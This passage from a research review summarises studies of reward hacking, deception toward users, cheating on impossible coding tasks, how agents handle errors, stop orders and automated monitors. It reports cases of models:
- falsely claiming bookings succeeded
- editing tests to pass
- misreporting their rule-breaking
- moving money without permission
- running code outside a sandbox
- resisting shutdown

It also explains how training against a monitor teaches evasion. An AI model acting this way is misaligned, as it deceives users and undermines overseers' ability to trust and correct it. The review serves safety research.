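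Users of a product may be easier to exploit than paid judges because a conversation reveals something about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, talked the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had not tried to book it. Lang and colleagues' formal model predicts much the same behavior when raters see only part of the record.

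In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to users tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. If every conversation with the 2% goes wrong and all the rest go well, the overall failure rate is only 2%, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

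The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues accept that the models' ratings are unrealistic in some settings. The study shows what training does if a few users rate this way, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

### A filter that becomes part of the reward

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference to the therapy model's behavior, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, a behavior the filter was less likely to catch.

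Once a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, the monitor is no longer an independent check on the result. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of lies and 20% of evasions, and nine out of ten bad conversations contain lies while the rest contain only evasions. It catches 87.5% of bad conversations. If developers train against its verdicts until only evasions remain, the unchanged monitor catches just 20%. It also raises fewer alarms, which looks like progress.

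A filter can still be worth using if developers keep a second check whose results are never used in training. Even this check becomes less reliable if they repeat the training with small changes until the check flags nothing, because choosing among runs by its results is also a form of optimisation. Inspecting a sample of conversations by hand, from the same population as the training data, would be slower but less vulnerable to this problem.

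### From one shortcut to a general habit

In 2025, MacDiarmid and others found that training a model on open reward hacking also increases its misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, according to the summary in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). One explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal in its own right. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

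A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so telling them apart requires cases where the grader rewards something else. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, the researchers swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

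The models came from different points in the training of OpenAI's o3. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also rose during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. This makes it unlikely that later versions were simply more receptive to documents of any kind.

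Deliberate training in reward hacking also had a large effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in tests that the training had not included.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these rates are weak evidence about the product OpenAI released. But they suggest that ordinary training to improve ability can produce reward-seeking without anyone intending it. Adding more training tasks may not remove it, because a model can score just as well by correctly predicting what the grader prefers as by doing what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues also warn that such a model could pass tests of good behaviour for the wrong reason.

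Their warning also applies to a more hopeful result. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding good traits in realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of benchmarks, including some far from the training domains. This suggests that good habits may spread as bad ones can. But the benchmarks also have graders, so scores could have risen partly because the model got better at predicting what graders reward. Repeating the test with contrasting documents would help distinguish this from a real improvement in the model's traits.

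### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a bad habit from spreading without repairing the grader. During training, developers explicitly instruct the model to behave in the unwanted way, for example to "make the tests pass by any means". The model then takes the shortcut because it was told to, so training is less likely to make the shortcut a general habit. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

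The method works only if the instruction draws out the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) finds that prompts which draw out more of the behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards. Developers can therefore easily test a prompt before training, and many prompts fail. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to produce bad medical advice and broader misbehaviour often produced neither, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers had to write ten versions of one prompt to find a stronger one, which told the model to play a villainous adviser.

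Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), describes two side effects. Suppressing one trait can change another, as when inoculation against answering in Spanish affected how much the model wrote in capitals. The model may also keep the unwanted trait and show it when a prompt resembles the training instruction. A user who types "just get the tests to pass" could easily trigger this. Those experiments covered only training on examples, not reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues judge from later work that inoculation is a partial remedy and can still generalise badly.

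Inoculation still rewards the shortcut, so it seems best as a backup defence against undiscovered faults in the grader. When developers know of a fault, fixing it is better than teaching the model to exploit it on request.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A broken task is an especially bad training example because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the wrong behaviour on it. If a test checks for the wrong tax figure, for example, correct code scores 0, and any attempt that scores 1 must have bypassed the test or reproduced its error. One broken task in a hundred may therefore do more harm than its share suggests.

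Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often finished models cheat on coding tasks that can't be passed honestly. They took problems from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In some tasks one expected value changed, and in others two tests required different results from the same code. They instructed the agents to put the specification first and to stop and report flawed tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

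On SWE-bench, the harder benchmark, which uses real software projects with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of the short programming puzzles with one wrong value. Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for them, or changing how the program compared values.

Zhong and colleagues also measured several remedies, each of which interrupts the problem at a different place:

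- **Clearer instructions.** On puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% under the loosest one to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the larger projects, the effect was much smaller, from 66% to 54% for GPT-5.
- **Less access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not edit them kept most of the honest performance and left the other forms of cheating possible.
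- **A way to stop.** When agents could flag a task for a person and end the attempt, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, improved much less.

The fall from 92% to 1% is partly due to removing a contradictory instruction. The loosest prompt required agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. The strict prompt did not have this contradiction, but GPT-5 still passed more than half the tasks on the larger projects.

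Giving agents more feedback by letting them resubmit after a failure raised honest success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, averaged across models, but raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Breaking Bad*. They used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern rose over the steps before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately cut cheating in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, but reducing it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing, which removes the signal an agent needs to correct itself. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in honest failures as in cheating, so it could not be used to tell the two apart.

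The simplest repair for training is to find and remove broken tasks. Running a known correct solution through the grader exposes many of them, and Zhong and colleagues used this check to discard SWE-bench tasks that failed in their set-up. The check cannot detect tasks whose tests also accept wrong solutions, so developers also need to run deliberately wrong solutions and see whether any pass.

### Paying for honest failure

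The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating without setting out to provoke it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, describes tests in which models had to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems while following stated rules. Every model tried to break the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

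A configuration mistake made one of the tests impossible. The model attempting it kept trying to get round the rules, ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. The incident did no damage, but it shows that a broken task can lead an agent to act well outside it.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more often in these tests, although they generally did in ImpossibleBench. AISI concludes that cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability, which fits the differences between companies in both studies.

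When asked about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to breaking the rules. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. Current training does little to encourage honest reports if a report of failure scores 0 and an undetected shortcut scores 1.

Developers could encourage honest reports of failure over shortcuts by giving those reports their own score, s. Suppose the grader catches a shortcut with probability c and scores it 0 if caught and 1 otherwise. The shortcut then earns 1 − c on average, so on an impossible task, training favours the honest report when s is above 1 − c. If the grader catches 60% of shortcuts, s must be above 0.4. With a better grader, s could be lower.

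Even a generous score for reporting failure leaves an agent with a reason to try, provided effort isn't penalized. If success scores 1 and reporting failure scores s, which is less than 1, an agent that tries honestly, succeeds with probability p and otherwise reports failure has an expected score of p + (1 − p)s, which is more than s. At s = 0.5 and p = 0.1, however, trying adds only 0.05, so any larger penalty for long attempts would teach the agent to give up on tasks this hard. ImpossibleBench is somewhat reassuring because the option to stop only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, but those agents had the option during a task and had not been trained to use it.

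The grader must also check that the report is true. If it rewards reports that merely sound candid, the report becomes another proxy. Checking a report should often be easier than grading the whole task, because a statement such as "I changed the expected value in this test" can be checked against a particular line in the record.

### How close these experiments come to production training

The studies differ in how closely they reproduce real training. Wen and colleagues used real judges and a standard training method on small models. Gao and colleagues and Williams and colleagues replaced people with models. Højmark and colleagues came closest to production because they studied versions of o3 from a company's own training run, but they had to plant false beliefs to measure the effect. They also cite an Anthropic report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8, without any such staging,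 speculated about what a grader would check and shaped their answers to suit it.

Experiments can exaggerate the problem because researchers choose rewards they know are faulty. Companies train on many tasks with many graders, and their engineers fix the faults they find. A shortcut that earns reward in one task out of a thousand is reinforced far less than one that earns it every time.

Training experiments can also understate how often faulty rewards cause misbehaviour in the models people use. Production training runs for longer and uses more capable models, which are more likely to find a rare fault in the reward. Models that recognise an evaluation may behave better in it than they would elsewhere, and OpenAI says that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. To measure how often the misbehaviour occurs, a company would have to audit a sample of the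 high-scoring trajectories from its own training runs, using a check that was not part of the reward.

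## Experiments on agents handling errors during a task

During a task, an agent has to handle a mistake using its existing model, its context (the text the model receives as input) and its tools' output. To study this, researchers either plant an error at a known point in a task or read the records of failed runs, then trace what the agent does after the error.

### Noticing an error

In 2023, Huang and others had language models review their own answers to reasoning problems without outside information, such as a test result. The reviews often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, according to the summary in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026).

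When a model reviews its own answers, its accuracy can fall even if it rarely spoils a right one. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right at first, then fixes 20% of the wrong ones on review but spoils 3% of the right ones. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points from the fixes and falls by 2.7 from the new errors, ending at 89.3%. The risk is greater for a model that is more accurate to begin with, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

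Chen and colleagues asked whether models miss their own errors because they can't detect them or because of where the errors appear. Each message in a chat model's input has a label, called a role, that marks it as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. The researchers planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the model did not correct it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs they first added an exact copy of the false statement, labelled as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the agent's memory.

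A second language model read each response and counted a correction only if the response explicitly identified the planted statement as wrong. A response that used 80 instead of 96 without comment did not count.

The researchers tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, mostly with 30 tasks each. In 10 of the 12, at least one relabelled copy made the model name the error significantly more often, and nine of these results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For two of the models, the researchers also scored the final answers to the arithmetic problems.

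| Model | Copy of the error | Named the error | Right final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | none | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | memory entry | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | memory entry | 86.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | tool result | 3.3% | 86.7% |

Naming the error more often did not raise final accuracy, because the models were already getting most answers right without naming it. With the audit instruction alone, Llama named the planted error in none of its 30 tasks, yet it gave the right answer in 21 of them by reworking the problem. None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant, so the fall from 21 right answers to 17 with the memory label may be chance, although Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that states a replacement value sometimes commits to a wrong one.

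Naming an error can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer. If the agent recalculates without mentioning the error, the false statement stays in the record, where another agent or an overseer may rely on it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models fail to correct themselves largely because of how the error is labelled, not because they lack the ability. They have good evidence that the label matters. When they repeated the false statement inside the model's own reasoning, Qwen's correction rate rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, so drawing attention to the statement was not enough. General warnings that earlier steps might be wrong did no better. But the experiment does not show that relabelling would help an agent find an error when nobody knows where it is, because the researchers had planted the error and knew which statement to copy. In earlier work that they cite, models could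 repair a reasoning error when told where it was but could not find it themselves.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to correct, because they didn't come from the model's own misunderstanding. A model that has misread a question will probably misread it again when it recalculates. Some models trained to reason at length also had little room to improve, because with the audit instruction alone, gpt-oss-20B named the error in 77% of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 did so every time in a smaller test.

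Errors can also reach an agent through its tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. In most runs, one tool call went wrong. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

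Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where it returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where the tool had worked properly. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the wrong-value runs, they actually recognised only about 44% of the wrong values. Agents could have detected many of the wrong values from the context, for example a fuel level greater than the tank could hold.

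An instruction to check every result did not help. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan contrasts this with earlier work in which a short warning did help models asked to judge a single tool output. An agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to follow, which may be why a general reminder has less effect.

Using a model that reasons for longer did not help either. Compared with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models reported 9.3 percentage points fewer problems and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. Some of the difference in reporting may come from the scoring, which counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. The comparison included only three pairs of models, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool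 calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

### When one error leads to others

Sinha and others (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether mistakes in a model's context make its next steps worse. At each turn, the model looked up numbers in a list and added them to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at a later turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

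Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text to match what came before, which may be why a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but size alone did not remove the effect. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

Self-conditioning adds to the live-error model a second way for errors to cause further errors, since it affects steps that make no use of the earlier wrong answer. A harness might reduce it by deleting failed attempts from the context, but the agent may then repeat them because it has no record that they failed.

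Errors can also grow through feedback from the world outside the model. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan and others, 2024) describes an agent that writes social media posts and uses the engagement they get to write the next ones. In simulations, both engagement and toxicity rose over successive rounds. Pan and others call this in-context reward hacking because the agent pursues a measurable goal at the expense of unstated ones while its model stays the same. In another of their examples, an agent paying a bill receives an accurate error message about insufficient funds, but treats it as an obstacle and moves money from another account without permission. A test that ends after one round would miss both problems, so they recommend testing agents over more rounds of feedback.

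A single error can ruin the rest of a task even if it doesn't multiply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Each decision to wait was reasonable given the agent's false belief that Alex had received the question.

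In systems of several agents, a false belief can spread from one agent to another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and others, 2025) sorted these systems' failures into types, such as leaving the task or verifying it wrongly. According to Kraishan's summary, it traced most failures to how people had specified the system and how its agents coordinated, and fewer to the limits of the underlying model.

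These types describe the final error in a run, which may come long after the fault that caused it. Wang and colleagues therefore traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. A separate copy of Claude read each run in full and annotated it. Claude found what Cemri and others call incorrect verification in 44 runs. These 44 failures began with wrong decisions, invented facts, garbled handoffs, misread observations and faulty instructions, so a better verifier would have needed different information in each case.

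Faults typically appeared early in a run. In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault appeared 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Overall, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that the agent never performed. Agents kept and reused the error in 74 of the 95 runs, but Claude marked only 23 as cascades. This suggests that most errors in the sample persisted without causing more errors.

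No human checked Claude's annotations, so the finer categories are uncertain. The researchers compared the step Claude marked as the start of each failure with the step that existing human labels marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. Even accurate labels would not always match, because the decisive step can come well after the first fault.

Longer runs go wrong more often, but this alone does not show that one error leads to another. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated work scenarios where another model played a user who pressed them to cut corners. Raising the limit from four exchanges to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4% on 180 scenarios, and from 62.9% to 80.0% on scenarios about staying reliable over many steps. If every exchange had carried the same independent risk, the 62.9%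 would have risen to about 92%. The smaller rise may mean that some runs ended early or that some scenarios were easier. Either way, the totals are no evidence that the risk grows from one exchange to the next.

### Repairing the error

In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

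An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, or 31%. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. The second number is higher because agents sometimes changed course when no problem had been flagged. None of the responses fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop in a different form.

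The study included only failed runs, so the finding that no response worked is less bad than it sounds. If an agent had found its error and completely repaired it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls could have detected each error and acted on it. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
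| --- | --- |
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| A fresh check of the environment before acting on a belief | 43% |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

These figures are suggestions about where to look, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The top entry needs particular caution because a language model made the assessment, and the judge it favoured would usually be another language model. The sample also leaves out successful runs, so we cannot use it to estimate how many false alarms each control would raise. For fabrications, a rule against storing any fact without a source looks promising because a program can enforce it without deciding whether the fact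 is true.

In some runs, self-correction by the agents could not have helped. In Magentic-One, one agent directs several others. In 26 of its 58 failed runs in the original collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the directing agent and ended its work. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent. Wang and colleagues found these crashes by searching the raw text, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgment. A developer who relied on the labels would have spent time improving an agent that was not at fault.

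Agents generally correct their errors better with outside evidence than by reviewing their own reasoning. A failed test or a new database query can give an agent information it didn't have when it made the mistake, whereas an agent that rereads the same text often repeats its original misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues observe that successful self-correction in earlier studies usually relied on an external signal, such as the result of running code, or on special training.

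The outside evidence must also be independent of the error. If a stored copy of a price is out of date, reading it again returns the same wrong price. Tests have the same weakness when the agent wrote them from its own faulty code, as in the refund example. A developer can reduce this weakness by taking the tests' expected values from the specification and checking important facts against a second source.

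An agent can also find the right evidence and fail to act on it. In one scenario built by Jia and colleagues, an agent had to update a building permit whose summary listed every inspection as passed. The agent looked up the source records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. Under pressure from the simulated user, it then wrote that it had found no discrepancy and closed the permit. A rule in the permit software that blocks closure while an inspection is pending would have prevented this, whether or not the agent paid attention to the records. Where developers can write such a rule, it seems safer than another instruction to be careful.

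Training can make agents better at recovering from errors. Kraishan cites a study, PALADIN, which planted tool errors in recorded tasks and trained agents to recover from them. The recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. This fits the imitation-learning experiments, in which learners got stuck because the expert's demonstrations contained no recoveries. Agents trained on one set of tool errors may still do badly on unfamiliar ones.

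Recovery is hard to measure because agents don't do the same thing every time. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task with no planted fault left the environment in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, agents reached the fault-free state in 59% to 60% of runs, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

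The result for wrong values can overstate recovery. If an agent reads a false account balance and repeats it to the user, the measure can count the run as recovered because nothing in the environment has changed. Partly for this reason, the experiment cannot show how much noticing an error helps. Among runs with the same type of fault, those in which the agent noticed the problem recovered more often, but this association weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

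### Undoing actions that have already taken effect

Correcting a false belief does not reverse a payment the agent has made because of it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents recover when a fault interrupts an action that changes an outside system. The researchers ran each task twice under matched conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and measured recovery only on tasks the agent completed without the fault. This way, an agent that could not do a task at all was not counted as recovering badly.

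In the main experiment, the outside service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation never arrived. For example, an agent renewing a subscription receives a timeout even though the customer has already paid. If the agent sends the request again, the customer may pay twice.

Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs under normal conditions, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When the system repeated failed requests up to three times, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate action. With two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, this method recovered 21.5% of cases and produced duplicates in 58.4% of runs. The set-up included a fixed retry rule, so these results reflect the rule as well as the models' judgment.

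A standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. Adding keys raised recovery by only about 11 percentage points in each group of models, and neither gain was statistically reliable. The gains were small mainly because only three of the 12 services checked the keys. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 check them, the same commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates.

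Keys are less dependable when a model writes the second request from scratch. Wang and colleagues point out that the new request may differ from the original, so a key calculated from its contents would no longer match. If a customer wants two identical payments, the method in *UndoBench* gives both requests the same key, and the service would drop one. It would be safer for the harness to assign a key to each intended action and resend the stored request unchanged.

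Agents can also check whether an action has already happened before repeating it. On four tasks that could fail at any stage, the commercial models' recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred.

| When the fault occurred | Repeat the request | Check before repeating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before anything changed | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

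Checking made no difference when nothing had changed yet, and it helped most when the agent only needed to find out whether the action had gone through. When a change was half-finished, checking worked in one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and continue from there. In a version-control task, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. In a storage task, the check could not detect the incomplete upload. In such cases, an agent needs both a way to see the half-finished work and a permitted way to repair it. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after their main experiment, so its results need confirmation on other tasks.

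Checkpoints are saved copies of a system's state that can be restored later. They work well for files and databases under the developer's control, but *UndoBench* left them out because nobody can save and restore the state of a remote payment service. Restoring only the agent is also dangerous because it erases the agent's record of what it did after the checkpoint without reversing the effects, so the agent may make the same payment again. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen with current checkpoint software.

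In the researchers' own sample of 95 runs, by Claude's assessment, restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake again. A useful restore therefore needs to add new information, such as a corrected instruction or a note about what failed. For the agent that renamed its account, the restore would also need to change the name back.

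### Stopping when told to

Fewer experiments test whether agents stop on request. The full set of 1,072 scenarios by Jia and colleagues includes some that test whether an agent accepts an interruption and others that test whether it resists or delays a correction. Across 12 agents and all types of scenario, a panel of language models judged an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. Failures to accept interruption or correction were among the less common types. Unsafe behavior was far more common in scenarios with misleading information, where the main judge, GPT-5.4, rated 77.9% of runs unsafe.

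Jia and colleagues suggest that agents did better when the boundary was clear and the trigger was explicit. Kraishan's tool experiment fits this explanation, since agents responded far more reliably to explicit error messages than to wrong values. An order to stop is about as explicit as feedback can be. The harder case is an agent that should stop without an order because the situation has changed, such as one that discovers its instructions are based on a false report.

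These results are only moderately reliable. When people labelled 160 of the runs, their individual verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 78.1% of the time, and pairs of people agreed with each other 80% of the time. Most runs also lasted at most four exchanges, so they provide little evidence about a stop order that arrives hours into a task. One of the accident investigations concerns an email agent that ignored messages telling it to stop. In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

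A stop message works only if the agent reads and obeys it, so it relies on the model whose judgment is in doubt. The agent may also read it late, since a model usually reads new messages only between steps. If the harness blocks further tool calls instead, the stop works even when the model misreads the message or disagrees with it. The overseer can still send an explanation so that the agent can report what it was doing.

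In a smaller set of runs, Jia and colleagues found that agents with fewer unsafe runs tended to make more progress on their tasks. Greater overall ability could explain both, so the result doesn't show that improving safety makes an agent more productive. Some agents with similarly low rates of unsafe behaviour differed in how often they refused to continue when a safe option was available.

An automatic limit on the number of steps can end a run that nobody is watching, but it distinguishes poorly between healthy and failing runs. Kraishan capped every run at 15 tool calls. The cap ended 23.2% of runs without a planted fault and 24.8% to 31.7% of runs with one. A rule based on lack of progress might do better, although exact repetition is a poor sign that progress has stopped. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, but repeated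 the call with identical arguments in fewer than 2%.

A stop order can also arrive in the middle of an action. *UndoBench* used faults rather than stop orders, but both can leave a change half finished, and agents recovered least often from that state. A stop procedure for an agent that alters outside systems should therefore treat blocking new actions, which can happen at once, separately from interrupting the current one. For a database update, it may be safest to let the current operation finish or have the database reverse it. If the agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, every further payment does harm, so it is better to interrupt it immediately and sort out the incomplete transfer afterwards.

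## Tests of automated monitors

When no person is watching an agent, its harness can block the next tool call only if an automated monitor triggers the block. Most monitors are language models, and what they can judge depends on which parts of the agent's record they receive.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that receive different parts of the record. An action-only monitor receives the agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs. A reasoning-only monitor receives the inputs and the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. A full-context monitor receives all of this. A monitor can usually spot a deleted database from the actions alone. But if an agent does research badly, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of which it was.

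Some monitors give a yes-or-no verdict, and some also name the type of risk. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts its monitor to give a score from 0 to 100, similar to the probability that the trajectory contains something unethical. Developers using such scores choose a threshold, and every score above it raises an alarm.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 34 hours, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the total falls to about 109 alarms. Review then takes less than four hours, and about one alarm in twelve is real.

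A better monitor could reduce false alarms. Raising the threshold on the same monitor also reduces them, but it lets more harmful actions through. Suppose the higher threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% and saves about 30 hours of review, but catches only 6 of the 10 harmful actions, three fewer than the lower threshold. The lower threshold is then worthwhile only if catching a harmful action is worth more than ten hours of a reviewer's time.

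That comparison assumes that someone reads every alarm. One person can read 240 in eight hours. If they pick at random from the 1,009, they will find about two of the real ones. With the higher threshold, they would find all six.

The number of alarms can depend heavily on the threshold. OpenAI had its models redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks with simulated tools, and a monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) at level 3, which covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 13.6% at level 1 or 2. At those rates, 100,000 tasks would produce 63 serious alarms and about 13,600 milder ones, which would take over 450 hours to read. Low-severity misbehaviour includes overstating success, so the alarms that reviewers have no time to read may concern the reports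 that users rely on to correct an agent.

Most test sets hide this problem because failures are far more common in them than in real use. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists five collections in which 41% to 53% of the agent trajectories are unsafe. For one of these, *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 tool-using trajectories with language models and had five people check the labels. The trajectories include delayed risks, where something planted early takes effect only several turns later.

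The highest-scoring monitor, GPT-5.4, caught 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories, and 68.5% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe trajectories. At those rates, if only one trajectory in 10,000 were unsafe, about one alarm in 4,500 would be real. Ordinary work should produce fewer false alarms, because many of the safe trajectories in the test share a scenario with an unsafe one. Gemini 3 Flash caught 71.0% of the unsafe trajectories and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. It ranks lower on the benchmark's combined score but could be the better choice where harm is rare.

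Some specialised guard models missed almost all the unsafe trajectories. Llama Guard 3, from a family designed to screen conversations, caught 3.8% of them, and Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4%. Their overall accuracy was still just above 50%, because half the trajectories were safe and the models rarely flagged anything.

Even when an alarm is correct, the reviewer may look in the wrong place if the monitor misidentifies the problem. GPT-5.4 identified the right source of risk in 33.6% of unsafe trajectories and the right type of failure in 13.5%, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 14 types. In such cases, the estimate of two minutes per alarm is probably too low.

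### Single actions and whole trajectories

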